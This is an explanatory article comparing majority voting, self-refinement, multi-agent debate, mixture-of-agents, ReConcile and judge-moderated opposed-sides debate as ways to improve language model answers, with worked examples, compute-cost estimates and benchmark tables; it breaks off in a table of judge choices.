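# Multi-model debate and cooperation for better language model answers, compared with generator-evaluator systems

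## What are debate, voting and generator-evaluator systems?

Debate, voting and generator-evaluator systems are methods for getting better answers from language models by running them several times on the same question. A language model is a program that continues a given text, such as a question, one small piece at a time. In a voting system, one model answers the question many times, and the most common answer is chosen. In a debate, several models, or several copies of one, answer the question, read each other's answers and revise their own. In a generator-evaluator system, a generator model writes candidate answers and an evaluator model checks or criticises them. In their basic form, these methods leave the models unchanged and use more computation to answer each question, which researchers call test-time scaling. It is unclear whether conversation between models is the best use of that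 computation, and much of the research tries to find out.

### Why two runs of one model differ

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that makes the distribution flatter or more peaked. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy case of a customer-service program choosing what to do about a refund. At a temperature of 1, looking up the order has a probability of 0.637, passing the case to a human 0.202, asking for clarification 0.142 and refusing 0.019. At 0.5 the favourite rises to 0.869; at 2 it falls to 0.453.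 So even with a clear favourite, more than a third of runs at temperature 1 start some other way. Every later token depends on the ones already chosen, and a single different draw can therefore lead to a different answer. Two programs written from one prompt may differ in the name of a variable or, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, in the whole algorithm.

At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same output. In practice, the output can vary when a model runs on a provider's servers. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) repeated one test five times on each of ten models. Nine offered no control over temperature, and the tenth, fixed at zero, was no more consistent than the others. Hydari and Iqbal attribute this kind of variation to how the servers process requests, such as which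 other requests are in the same batch.

Differences between runs make results harder to reproduce, but all the methods here depend on them. If every run produced the same text, nine runs would contain no more information than one. Because runs differ, some may be right where others are wrong, and a method must then pick or combine their answers. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) separates coverage, the chance that at least one candidate is correct, from the quality of the procedure that turns the candidates into a final answer.

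### The single-model baselines

The baseline that uses the least compute is one chain-of-thought answer, meaning that the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a school problem, paraphrased here: if someone bakes four trays of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, how many does each person get? Writing out the steps (4 × 24 = 96, then 96 / 16 = 6), instead of answering directly, raised accuracy on problems of this type from 16% to 47% in the 2022 work that introduced the technique.

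Majority voting, or self-consistency, samples several such answers independently, ignores the reasoning and returns the most frequent result. If five runs on the cookie problem end in 6, 6, 3, 6 and 96, the vote returns 6. The run that answered 3 read "two dozen" as twelve, and the run that answered 96 forgot to divide. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed the method on the hypothesis that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of PaLM, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics.

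Voting needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or letters, so it does not work for essays. It also amplifies the model's existing tendency to be right or wrong. On a question with two possible answers, a nine-run vote raises accuracy from 60% to about 73% but lowers it from 40% to about 27%. When mistakes concentrate on one wrong answer that is more common than the correct one, more samples make the vote more likely to choose it.

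Best-of-N selection also draws N independent answers, but it scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 96% for p = 0.3 and N = 9. That figure measures only coverage, the chance that the samples include a correct answer, and the scorer still has to identify that answer. The scorer may be a program that runs tests or, as *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes, a verifier model that scores or ranks the solutions. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) says that scoring can select a correct answer that few samples reached, but depends heavily on how reliable the scorer is, whereas voting is more robust but has a lower ceiling.

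Self-refinement uses the extra runs one after another. The model writes a draft, criticises it in response to a second prompt, and revises it in response to a third prompt that includes the criticism. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) ran this cycle up to four times, stopping early if the feedback indicated that no more work was necessary. They kept earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt so that the model would not repeat mistakes. In one of their examples, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The model criticises the program as slow and suggests the formula n(n + 1)/2, which it then uses in the revision.

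The results, from older models, varied widely by task. GPT-4 improved from 15% to 45% on a task that required a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, but only from 92.9% to 93.1% on school mathematics. Madaan and colleagues blamed the feedback step, because ChatGPT responded that everything looked good in 94% of the mathematics cases. Gains exceeded five points when an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong. A missing word in a sentence is easy to spot, but a model has much more trouble finding the flaw in an argument it has just produced. Van Duijn and colleagues raise a more general doubt by asking why a model that can improve its answer on request did not give the better answer to begin with.

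### Equal partners, or a worker and a checker

Multi-model systems differ in whether their agents all do the same job. An agent here is one instance of a model with its own prompt and its own place in the exchange, so three agents may well be three copies of the same model.

In a symmetric design, such as peer debate, all agents have the same role. Suppose three agents try the cookie problem, and A and B answer 6 while C answers 3. Each then receives the other two solutions and writes a new one. C's new solution may account for the missing dozen and give 6, but A and B could also switch to 3. In opposed-sides debate, one agent is instructed to defend 6 and another to attack it, and a judge model decides. This design is a hybrid because the debaters have equal roles but the judge does not. Mixture-of-agents is closer to collaborative drafting. Several models write answers, another layer of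 models reads and rewrites them, and a final model merges the results.

In an asymmetric design, the generator would write the solutions ending in 6 and 3, and the evaluator would read the question with each solution and reject the one ending in 3 because two dozen is 24. The generator doesn't have to see the verdict, since the system can return the remaining answer. An evaluator is a verifier if it accepts, rejects or scores answers, a critic if it writes comments for a later revision, and a judge if it chooses between others' answers or arguments.

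"Asymmetric" can mean several things, though, and experiments often change more than one of them at a time. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, distinguishes two: whether some agents have special authority, as a judge does, and whether the agents differ in such things as size, model family or training data. For generator-evaluator systems, it helps to distinguish four meanings.

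A model's role is either to produce answers or to assess them. The same model can take both roles, as in self-refinement, where it does each job under a different prompt. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Models of different sizes can have the same role. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters both write drafts, with identical instructions.

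Evaluators of the same size can also differ in training. An evaluator may be an ordinary model prompted to give a verdict, or it may have been specially trained on examples of correct and faulty solutions. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) discusses this distinction at length.

Access to information is perhaps the easiest advantage to overlook. Zhang and colleagues describe evaluators that run a candidate program on test cases, or search for documents that support or contradict an answer the generator gave from memory. Such an evaluator can be better than the generator at spotting errors without being more capable, because it has information the generator lacks. If a large, specially trained verifier with a code interpreter improves a small generator's answers, we can't tell from the improvement alone which of these advantages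 was responsible.

### What an extra answer costs

Any of these methods should beat a single answer, given enough extra computation. Comparing them is more informative when each method is allowed the same amount, which requires deciding what to count.

The simplest unit to count is the generation, one complete answer by one model. Three agents that answer once and revise twice produce 3 × 3 = 9 generations, so the natural comparison is a vote over nine independent samples. The count is ambiguous for the original peer debate, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), which used three agents and two rounds. That makes six generations if the first answers count as a round and nine if they do not.

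Debate requires more reading than independent sampling for the same number of generated answers, because each agent also reads the other agents' answers. Suppose three agents debate a 100-token question for three rounds, write 300-token answers, and reread the whole exchange before each revision. Each agent reads 100 tokens in the first round, 1,000 in the second (the question and three answers), and 1,900 in the third. Together they read 9,000 tokens, compared with 900 for nine independent samples.

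Running time is different again. A model can process all its input tokens together but must write its output one token at a time, and while it writes, the machine has to keep moving the model's parameters from memory to the processors. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate time from both the arithmetic and these memory transfers. With their formulas and hardware figures for the 70-billion-parameter model, on eight graphics processors handling 16 requests together, writing one token takes about as much machine time as reading twelve. Applied to the example, this gives:

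| | Nine independent samples | Three agents, one answer and two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Generations | 9 | 9 |
| Tokens written | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Tokens read | 900 | 9,000 |
| Estimated machine time | 0.49 s | 0.60 s |
| Answers that must wait for one another | none | three in a row |

The two methods use the same number of generations. Debate processes more than three times as many tokens but takes only about a quarter more machine time. A user with enough hardware to run all nine samples at once would wait roughly three times as long for the debate, since no agent can revise before the others have finished. These figures depend on the assumed lengths, and longer answers give the agents more to read. A paper can make debate look efficient or inefficient by its choice of unit, without necessarily being dishonest.

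Debate can use many more tokens than a single agent. For a small model that writes long reasoning, *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that a single agent used 1,811 tokens per question on GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with awkward numbers. Revision in isolation used 12,461 tokens and debate used 22,346. Counting generations is also an incomplete measure of computation, because models differ in size. In one mixture-of-agents set-up by Wunderlich and colleagues, five models write in each of three layers and one more merges the result, for 16 generations. Each token from a 70-billion-parameter model needs nearly nine times the arithmetic of one from an 8-billion-parameter model, so the total computation depends heavily on which of the 16 generations come from the larger model.

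### The usual test questions

Four sets of questions, or benchmarks, recur in this research:

- GSM8K has 8,500 school mathematics word problems, such as the one about cookies.
- MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 academic and professional subjects.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, with up to ten options per question where MMLU has four.
- CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

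All of these benchmarks have short answers that a program can mark. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) observes that when the answer is a single letter, it is trivial to check whether two runs agree and whether they are right. Short answers suit voting very well, but they also mean that evidence from these benchmarks applies only loosely to essays or advice. GSM8K also leaves strong models little room to show improvement. GPT-3 solved about 15% of it when the benchmark was new, but GPT-4 already solved 93% in the self-refinement experiments of 2023.

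## How do cooperating models revise and merge their answers?

Yilun Du, Shuang Li and colleagues described the original version of peer debate in 2023 in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Two designs that soon followed, mixture-of-agents and ReConcile, also have models read each other's work, but differ from debate in what each model reads and how the system turns several answers into one.

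### Peer debate, step by step

The method of Du and colleagues works through prompts alone, so it can run on commercial models whose internals are secret. With three agents it goes like this:

1. Each agent receives the question in a conversation of its own and writes a solution without seeing the others.
2. A program pastes the other two agents' solutions into a new message to each agent and asks for an updated answer.
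3. Each agent writes a new solution. Its own earlier solution is still in its conversation, so it has all three in front of it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
5. The program collects the last answers. If they differ, it returns the most frequent one.

In each round after the first, the agents read answers from the previous round, so none has the advantage of replying last. Du and colleagues' published code counts the independent answers as the first round. With three agents and two rounds, the agents therefore generate six answers, and each revises only once.

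In one of the paper's examples, two agents work over three rounds to find the number of gems in a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the correct total is 595 gems.

In the first round, Agent 2 finds 595. Agent 1 writes x for the number of rubies but takes the number of emeralds to be 2(x − 35), which subtracts the 35 in the wrong place and gives a total of 3x + 105. Agent 1 could still have worked out that x is 140, but it tries a few values, settles on x = 40 without justification, and answers 225.

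In the second round, Agent 1 reads the other solution and accepts that there are 140 rubies. But it makes a new version of its earlier mistake, computing the emeralds as 2 × 140 − 35 = 245, for a total of 560. Agent 2 repeats 595. In the third round, Agent 1 agrees with 140 rubies and 595 gems, so both agents now have the correct answer.

Agent 1's last reply contains no new calculation. It would have looked much the same if Agent 2 had been wrong, so we can't tell from the text whether Agent 1 found its mistake or just adopted Agent 2's answer. The agents also needed a third round to agree. After two rounds, the number used in the paper's main experiments, they would still have disagreed. The published code breaks ties in favour of the agent listed first, so it would have returned 560.

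### Stubborn and agreeable agents

Du and colleagues found their agents rather "agreeable", perhaps because developers train chat models on human feedback. How readily the agents agreed also depended on the wording of the revision prompt. When it asked each agent to base its updated response on the other agents' opinions, they agreed quickly. When it asked each agent to use those opinions as additional advice, they changed their answers less readily, so debates took more rounds to settle, and the final answers were more accurate. This is probably because quick agreement leaves little time to find a mistake before all the agents have adopted it. It's a little worrying that so small a change matters, because a test of debate is then partly a test of the prompt's wording.

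The procedure doesn't force the agents to agree, but in these experiments they almost always did. *Context Learning for Multi-Agent Discussion* (2026) reported that model instances in such discussions often fail to settle on one solution. The two findings may be compatible. The newer paper describes a typical set-up in which each instance starts with instructions representing a different perspective, whereas Du and colleagues gave all their agents the same prompt.

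Agents can agree on a wrong answer. Du and colleagues print one debate in which the agents abandon the correct answer, 40, for 38.4. They also report that agents that had converged on a wrong answer would confidently affirm it and cite the others' agreement as support.

### The results of 2023

The main experiments used GPT-3.5, the ChatGPT model of the time, with three agents and two rounds of debate. The arithmetic questions were expressions such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27. For the biographies, the model had to list facts about well-known computer scientists. "Reflection" in the table means that a single agent refines its own answer.

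| Accuracy, % | One answer | Reflection | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 75.0 ± 3.9 | 81.8 ± 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 4.3 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |
| Biographies | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 68.3 ± 2.9 | not reported | 73.8 ± 2.3 |
| MMLU | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | not reported | 71.1 ± 4.6 |

Debate comes out ahead on every task, but the tests were small. The published code runs GSM8K on 100 questions, and the error bars are standard errors. On arithmetic, debate's lead over a single answer is nearly three times the standard error of the difference, which is hard to put down to luck. Its lead over voting on GSM8K is four points, or four questions, and that is less than one standard error. (This treats the runs as independent. If both methods had the same questions, the real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller.)

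The voting figure for arithmetic also changed, from 69.0% in the 2023 preprint to 75.0% in the 2024 ICML conference version. The correction reduces debate's lead over voting on that task from 12.8 percentage points to 6.8.

Debate may also have won partly because it had twice as many generations. The vote used one answer from each of the three agents, while the debate used six. In later tests with matched budgets, debate had a smaller lead over voting, or none.

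Some of the gain in biography scores, from 66.0% to 73.8%, could come from agents leaving out doubtful facts, which readers may well want, rather than from agents getting more facts right. A program can't take a vote over free text, so the code scores each agent's final biography separately. A ChatGPT model checks the biography against a list of known facts and replies yes, no or uncertain for each, and the code leaves out the uncertain verdicts. Omitting a doubtful fact therefore need not lower the score, and Du and colleagues observe that agents tend to drop facts on which they disagree.

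Du and colleagues report that debate can reach a correct answer that none of the agents gave at the start. Voting can't do this, because it only chooses among the answers it receives. Asked for 10 + 20 × 23 + 3 − 11 × 18, two agents first answered 269 and 369, and after one exchange both gave the correct 275. On another expression, three agents began with 236, −214 and 210 and all ended with the correct 160. Du and colleagues say they found many such cases but give no count. The cases also don't isolate the effect of reading other agents' work, because each agent redid the calculation and might have succeeded on a second attempt without help. Reflection, where the agent sees only its own work, raised arithmetic accuracy from 67.0% to 72.1%, so part of the effect probably comes from trying twice.

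On arithmetic, accuracy kept rising with up to seven agents, and it levelled off at around four rounds. Later studies disagree on the best number of agents. Tillmann's review lists several studies in which accuracy peaked at three or four agents, and others in which it still rose at eight or more. Most of the reviewed studies that varied the number of rounds found a peak or plateau between two and five.

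Wunderlich and colleagues varied the number of agents and rounds using Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. With the 70-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose up to four agents and then fell. Extra rounds lowered accuracy with two agents and made no noticeable difference with more. Extra rounds sometimes helped on a different benchmark or with the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version, but the best debate result always came from two rounds. On questions of this kind, then, a single revision seems to provide most of the benefit of debate. This fits poorly with the treasure chest example, where the third round was decisive, but that is a single hand-picked example.

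### Mixture-of-agents: drafts and a final editor

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model tends to write a better answer when its prompt contains other models' answers, even if those answers are worse than what the model would have written alone. Mixture-of-agents therefore arranges models in layers, and the models neither converse nor vote.

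In their standard set-up, six open-weight models answer the question independently. These are the proposers. In the next layer the same six models each receive the question together with all six answers, and each writes a new answer that merges them. In the third and last layer a single model, the aggregator, merges the six new answers, and the user sees only its text. That makes 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 generations. If x_1 is the question and A_{i,j}(x_i) is the answer of model j in layer i, the input to the next layer is

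x_{i+1} = M(A_{i,1}(x_i), …, A_{i,n}(x_i)) + x_1

where M places the n answers in a fixed merging prompt and the plus sign joins two pieces of text. The merging prompt asks for one refined and accurate reply. It includes a warning that some of the answers may be biased or incorrect, and an instruction not to simply copy them.

In mixture-of-agents, a second-layer model may receive its own first draft as one of the six numbered texts, but it has no earlier conversation in which it gave that answer. In debate, each agent's previous answer stays in its conversation as something it has already said. Because mixture-of-agents ends with a model writing the final answer, it also works for essays and advice, where answers can't be tallied as votes.

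In one of the paper's cases, a user wants to talk about "Smooth", which they call a Rob Thomas song. One draft says the song is a collaboration between Thomas and the guitarist Carlos Santana, and another mentions its 12 weeks at the top of the American chart. The merged answer includes both facts. A GPT-4 model compared each text with a reference answer and gave the merged answer a 0.99 chance of being better. It gave the aggregator's own draft 0.35, but it also gave one of the other drafts 0.99, so a good selector could have done as well here. For a question about how to become an author, the best draft scored 0.16 and the merged answer 0.33, which a selector couldn't have matched by choosing among the drafts.

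When Wang and colleagues asked the aggregator model to pick the best draft instead of writing a new answer, the results were clearly worse than when it merged the drafts. The merged answers shared more wording with the drafts that a GPT-4 evaluator preferred than with the others, so the aggregator seems to favor some drafts over others as it writes.

The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 instructions like those real users give. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one by an earlier version of GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of wins, corrected for length. The mixture scored 65.1%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57.5%, and Qwen1.5-110B, the mixture's aggregator, scored 43.9% alone. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, the scores were very close, with 9.25 for the mixture, 9.19 for GPT-4o and 9.31 for GPT-4 Turbo. Both benchmarks measure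 what a GPT-4 model prefers, which is related to correctness, but the model can prefer a less correct answer. It may also favor a text that combines six drafts because that text covers more points.

Wang and colleagues also tested on MATH, a set of competition problems with definite answers. In the table, "Alone" refers to the first layer, where each model has seen only the question.

| Model in the merging role | Alone | After one merge | After two merges |
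|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B | 50.0% | 57.0% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.6% | 58.4% | 57.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 28.2% | 53.4% | 55.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the first merge. Mixtral's accuracy nearly doubles, but its prompt included answers from five other models, all of which did better than Mixtral alone. A weak model can improve a lot by copying the right answers. The obvious control would be a majority vote over the six first answers, which would have taken less compute than even one merge. The table doesn't include this control, so we don't know how much of the improvement depended on merging.

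More proposers helped on AlpacaEval. With a single merge by Qwen1.5-110B, the score was 47.8% with one proposer, 58.8% with two, 58.0% with three and 61.3% with six. Some models were much more useful as proposers than as aggregators. WizardLM had the highest score as a proposer (63.8%) but scored only 52.9% as an aggregator. The paper describes Llama 3 as good at both jobs, which is odd given its aggregator score of 45.0%.

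With this design, a chat user sees nothing until the last layer begins to write, so Wang and colleagues suggest using fewer layers to shorten the wait. Their cheaper version, with one merge and a smaller aggregator, still scored 59.3% on AlpacaEval at about the cost of GPT-4o.

### ReConcile: a round table with weighted votes

*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) keeps the discussion rounds of peer debate but changes the prompt and the vote. It used three different chatbots as agents: ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. Each agent first writes an answer, an explanation and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If all three answers agree, the process stops.

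Otherwise each agent receives a discussion prompt. A program groups the previous round's answers, so each agent might read that two agents answered yes and one answered no, followed by each side's explanations and confidences. For each of the other two agents, the prompt also contains four of what Chen and colleagues call convincing samples. These are questions that the other agent answered wrongly until it read a human-written explanation, and they serve as examples of how to persuade that agent. Each agent must then state which view it agrees or disagrees with and why, and give a new answer and confidence.

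The team's answer after round r is

â^(r) = argmax_a Σ_i f(p_i^(r)) · 1(a_i^(r) = a)

In words, each agent's answer counts with a weight that depends on its confidence p, and the answer with the largest total wins. The function f is there because language models nearly always report high confidence:

| Stated confidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| exactly 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 or more, below 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 or more, below 0.9 | 0.5 |
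| above 0.6, below 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 |

Suppose two agents answer yes with confidence 0.7 and the third answers no with confidence 0.9. A majority vote returns yes, and so does a vote weighted by the raw confidences, by 1.4 to 0.9. After the conversion, the totals are 0.6 for yes and 0.8 for no, so the more confident agent outvotes the other two. Whether this improves the answer depends on how well a model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy.

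Chen and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions from each benchmark. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that take several unstated steps to answer. AQuA has algebra problems, and the last benchmark involves working out dates. The table compares ReConcile with three baselines: one answer from Claude 2, the best of the three agents on these benchmarks; a vote over nine ChatGPT answers; and the best debate among three copies of a single model.

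| Accuracy, % | Claude 2, one answer | ChatGPT, nine-answer vote | Best debate of copies | ReConcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 73.7 | 74.7 | 71.3 | 79.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.7 | 73.3 | 68.3 | 74.7 |
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 85.3 |
| AQuA | 60.3 | 62.7 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Dates | 78.7 | 70.3 | 75.3 | 86.7 |

The gains are large on StrategyQA and dates, and they held up on the full test sets of those two benchmarks, where ReConcile scored 78.4% and 84.5%. Elsewhere ReConcile is about level with its best competitor. The nine-answer vote is a fair comparison in the number of model calls, since ReConcile makes three, six or nine per question and needed nine on only 12% of the GSM8K sample. But the vote used only ChatGPT. On the date questions, a single answer from Claude 2 was better than the nine-answer ChatGPT vote, so much of ReConcile's lead there may come from including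 Claude 2. A vote over nine Claude 2 answers, or over three answers from each model, would have been more informative.

One part of the results does separate the effect of discussion from that of voting. On StrategyQA, a weighted vote over the three models' independent answers was right 74.3% of the time. Accuracy was 77.0% after one round of discussion, 79.0% after two and 78.7% after three. Discussion therefore added nearly five points over voting alone, but used two or three times as many calls on the questions where the models disagreed. All three models also improved individually, ChatGPT the most, from 71.0% to 77.0%.

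Chen and colleagues removed parts of ReConcile one at a time to see which mattered. Accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 79.0% to 74.5% without the convincing samples, and to 72.2% when three copies of ChatGPT replaced the different models. Without the confidences it fell only to 77.7%, a difference of about one question in a hundred that could easily be noise. The exact weights are also somewhat suspect, because Chen and colleagues compared several sets on StrategyQA and GSM8K, two of the benchmarks in the main results. The convincing samples seem to have contributed more than the weighting, but they are harder to obtain because someone has to write explanations for questions with known answers. ReConcile still did well on the date questions, which came without such explanations.

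### How much each agent has to read

The prompts grow in different ways in the three designs. Let q be the length of the question, a the length of an answer and n the number of agents. In peer debate an agent keeps its whole conversation, so in round r it reads about

q + (r − 1)na

tokens, which increases with every round. In mixture-of-agents a model reads only the question and the previous layer's answers, or q + na, however many layers there are. ReConcile builds each discussion prompt from the previous round alone, so its length is also q + na, plus the convincing samples. For the earlier example of three agents, a 100-token question and 300-token answers, this comes to:

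| Tokens each agent reads | Second pass | Third pass | Fourth pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer debate | 1,000 | 1,900 | 2,800 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ReConcile, without samples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Adding agents greatly increases the amount of reading in every design, because each new agent writes an answer that all the others must read. If n agents debate a question of q tokens for R rounds and each answer is a tokens long, they read nRq + n²aR(R − 1)/2 tokens in total. With a 100-token question, 300-token answers and three rounds, going from three agents to six raises the total from 9,000 tokens to 34,200.

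The length of an exchange may affect answer quality as well as cost. Du and colleagues noticed that in long debates their models had trouble using the whole exchange and mostly responded to the latest messages. The same problem may explain why Wunderlich and colleagues found that, on Llama 3.1, extra layers in mixture-of-agents did less harm than extra rounds in debate and were often useful. They suggest that layers do better because the text doesn't accumulate. The most efficient mixtures had one more proposer than layers, such as four proposers and three layers.

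Several remedies shorten what the agents read. Du and colleagues had a model summarise the other agents' answers and passed on the summaries instead, and accuracy on arithmetic rose. Tillmann describes a system that splits the agents into small groups, which debate internally and send each other only summaries. Other systems drop the less useful agents or messages during the discussion. The designers of the largest team in Tillmann's review were able to use more than a thousand agents by strictly limiting how much of the conversation each agent passed on.

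## How does debate between opposed sides work, and does opposition help?

In peer debate, agents often agree before any of them has found the mistake. Opposed-sides debate tries to prevent this by telling one agent to disagree with another and letting a judge model decide. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known version to address a weakness of self-refinement.

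### Degeneration of thought

Liang and colleagues named this weakness degeneration of thought. Once a model is confident in an answer, asking it to reflect produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. To measure this, they had models debate or reflect for five rounds and marked by hand whether each round contradicted the one before. Models that reflected alone seldom contradicted themselves. The researchers suggest three causes: biases learned from training data, resistance to changing an answer, and a lack of outside feedback. The first two come from writing about human reflection, and they describe a language model's behavior more than they explain it.

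The pattern persists in reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought and re-examine them. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight such models wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the existing answer, and the share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. Many of the confirmed answers were correct, so frequent confirmation isn't a fault in itself. But the reflections used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) similarly found that in DeepSeek-R1, checking after the answer corrected only five failures, all of them formatting errors.

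### An affirmative side, a negative side and a judge

The remedy of Liang and colleagues uses three agents, normally copies of one model:

1. The affirmative side answers the question and explains its answer.
2. The negative side reads this. Its prompt states that it disagrees with the affirmative side's points, and asks for reasons and an answer.
3. The judge reads the whole exchange, H, and decides whether it contains a correct solution. If J_d(H) is true, the debate ends there.
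4. If not, both sides speak again in the same order, with the whole exchange in view.
5. After three rounds without a decision, the judge has to extract a final answer, a = J_e(H).

The agents take turns, unlike in peer debate, so the negative side always replies to the affirmative side's latest argument. The negative side has the same instruction whether the affirmative side is right or wrong, so the design depends on the judge to reject objections to correct answers.

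In one of the paper's puzzles, circle A has a third of the radius of circle B and rolls around the outside of B, without slipping, until it returns to its starting point. How many times does A revolve? If A has radius r, dividing B's circumference (6πr) by A's (2πr) suggests 3 revolutions, which was GPT-3.5's answer. When asked to reflect, it said it had understood the problem, used the right formula and calculated correctly, and it answered 3 again.

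The correct answer is 4. The centre of A stays r + 3r = 4r from the centre of B, so it travels 8πr. Dividing by A's circumference, 2πr, gives 4 revolutions. In the debate, the negative side objected that A turns three times about its own centre and once around B, for a total of four. This explanation is loose, but the extra revolution does come from the trip around B. The judge noted that only the negative side had counted both rotations, and chose 4.

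An objection can help even if it is wrong. In another question, Alice walks up a hill at 1 m/s and down at 3 m/s, and the debaters must find her average speed. The affirmative side averaged the two speeds and got 2 m/s. The negative side objected that finding her average speed requires knowing the distance. That is false, because the distance cancels. If each way is d metres, she covers 2d metres in d + d/3 seconds, an average of 1.5 m/s. But the objection turned the discussion to distance and time, and the debate ended with the correct answer.

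### Results on trick questions and ambiguous sentences

Liang and colleagues tested the method on 200 arithmetic questions of this kind, chosen because the intuitive answer is wrong. They also tested it on Chinese sentences that are mistranslated when taken literally. One sentence about destroying an enemy division uses a verb that usually means "eat up", and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 translated it that way. Three professional translators rated the translations from 1 to 5. The ratings below are for 200 sentences with an ambiguous word.

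| | Counter-intuitive arithmetic, accuracy | Ambiguous words, human rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one answer | 26.0% | 3.14 |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 28.0% | not reported |
| GPT-3.5, self-reflection | 27.5% | 3.43 |
| GPT-3.5, majority vote | 29.5% | not reported |
| GPT-3.5, opposed-sides debate | 37.0% | 3.78 |
| GPT-4, one answer | 51.0% | 3.41 |

These were good results for 2023, particularly the translation rating, which was higher than GPT-4's. On sentences with ambiguous grammar, the gains were smaller, from 3.43 to 3.67 in one group and from 3.57 to 3.67 in another, about level with GPT-4. In arithmetic, debate beat voting by 15 questions out of 200. This difference could be due to chance, since it is about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the runs as independent. The paper gives a temperature of 0 for its experiments. If this applied to the vote, the samples would have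 been nearly identical, and voting's score of 29.5% would understate what it can do.

Trick questions are also the most favourable test for a side that always disagrees. GPT-3.5 alone was wrong on 74% of the arithmetic questions, so an agent told to contradict it would usually be right. If the model answers a question correctly four times out of five, the same agent will usually object to a correct answer. Debate still helped on GSM8K, where it scored 73.8%, compared with 70.8% for self-reflection and 70.2% for chain of thought, so the judge must have rejected many of the bad objections.

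Liang and colleagues present two further measurements as evidence that debate reduces degeneration of thought. The difference in wording between the first translation and the later one, on a scale up to 100, rose from 19.3 with self-reflection to 49.7 with debate. The share of translations that violated common sense fell from 29.0% to 24.8%. The debate setup nearly guarantees the first result, because the two translations come from opponents, one of whom is told to disagree. The reduction in common-sense violations matters more, but it is a much smaller change.

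### How much disagreement, and for how long?

Liang and colleagues tested four versions of the instruction on how much to disagree, from one that required full consensus to one that required the debaters to disagree on every point. The default told debaters that they didn't have to fully agree, since the aim was to find the correct answer. Some disagreement was necessary for good translations, but requiring it on every point, which produced disagreement 98.8% of the time, did not work best. The researchers guess that constant opposition makes debaters argue to win.

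Most translation debates ended after one round. When Liang and colleagues fixed the number of rounds instead of letting the judge stop early, an automatic quality score was highest after the first round and fell as the debate went on. Even the best fixed length did worse than letting the judge decide. Stopping early probably works because it protects a good answer from an opponent that has to keep finding fault with it.

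Adding debaters lowered the average human rating of the translations, from 3.69 with two debaters to 3.58 with three and 3.49 with four. After reading about a tenth of these debates, Liang and colleagues concluded that the debaters lost track of one another's views as the text grew, and that the judge had more trouble extracting an answer. This may be less of a problem for newer models, which handle long texts better.

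### Which side does the judge choose?

Liang and colleagues counted whose translation the judge chose in 200 debates for each combination of models:

| Judge | Affirmative side | Negative side | Affirmative wins | Negative wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
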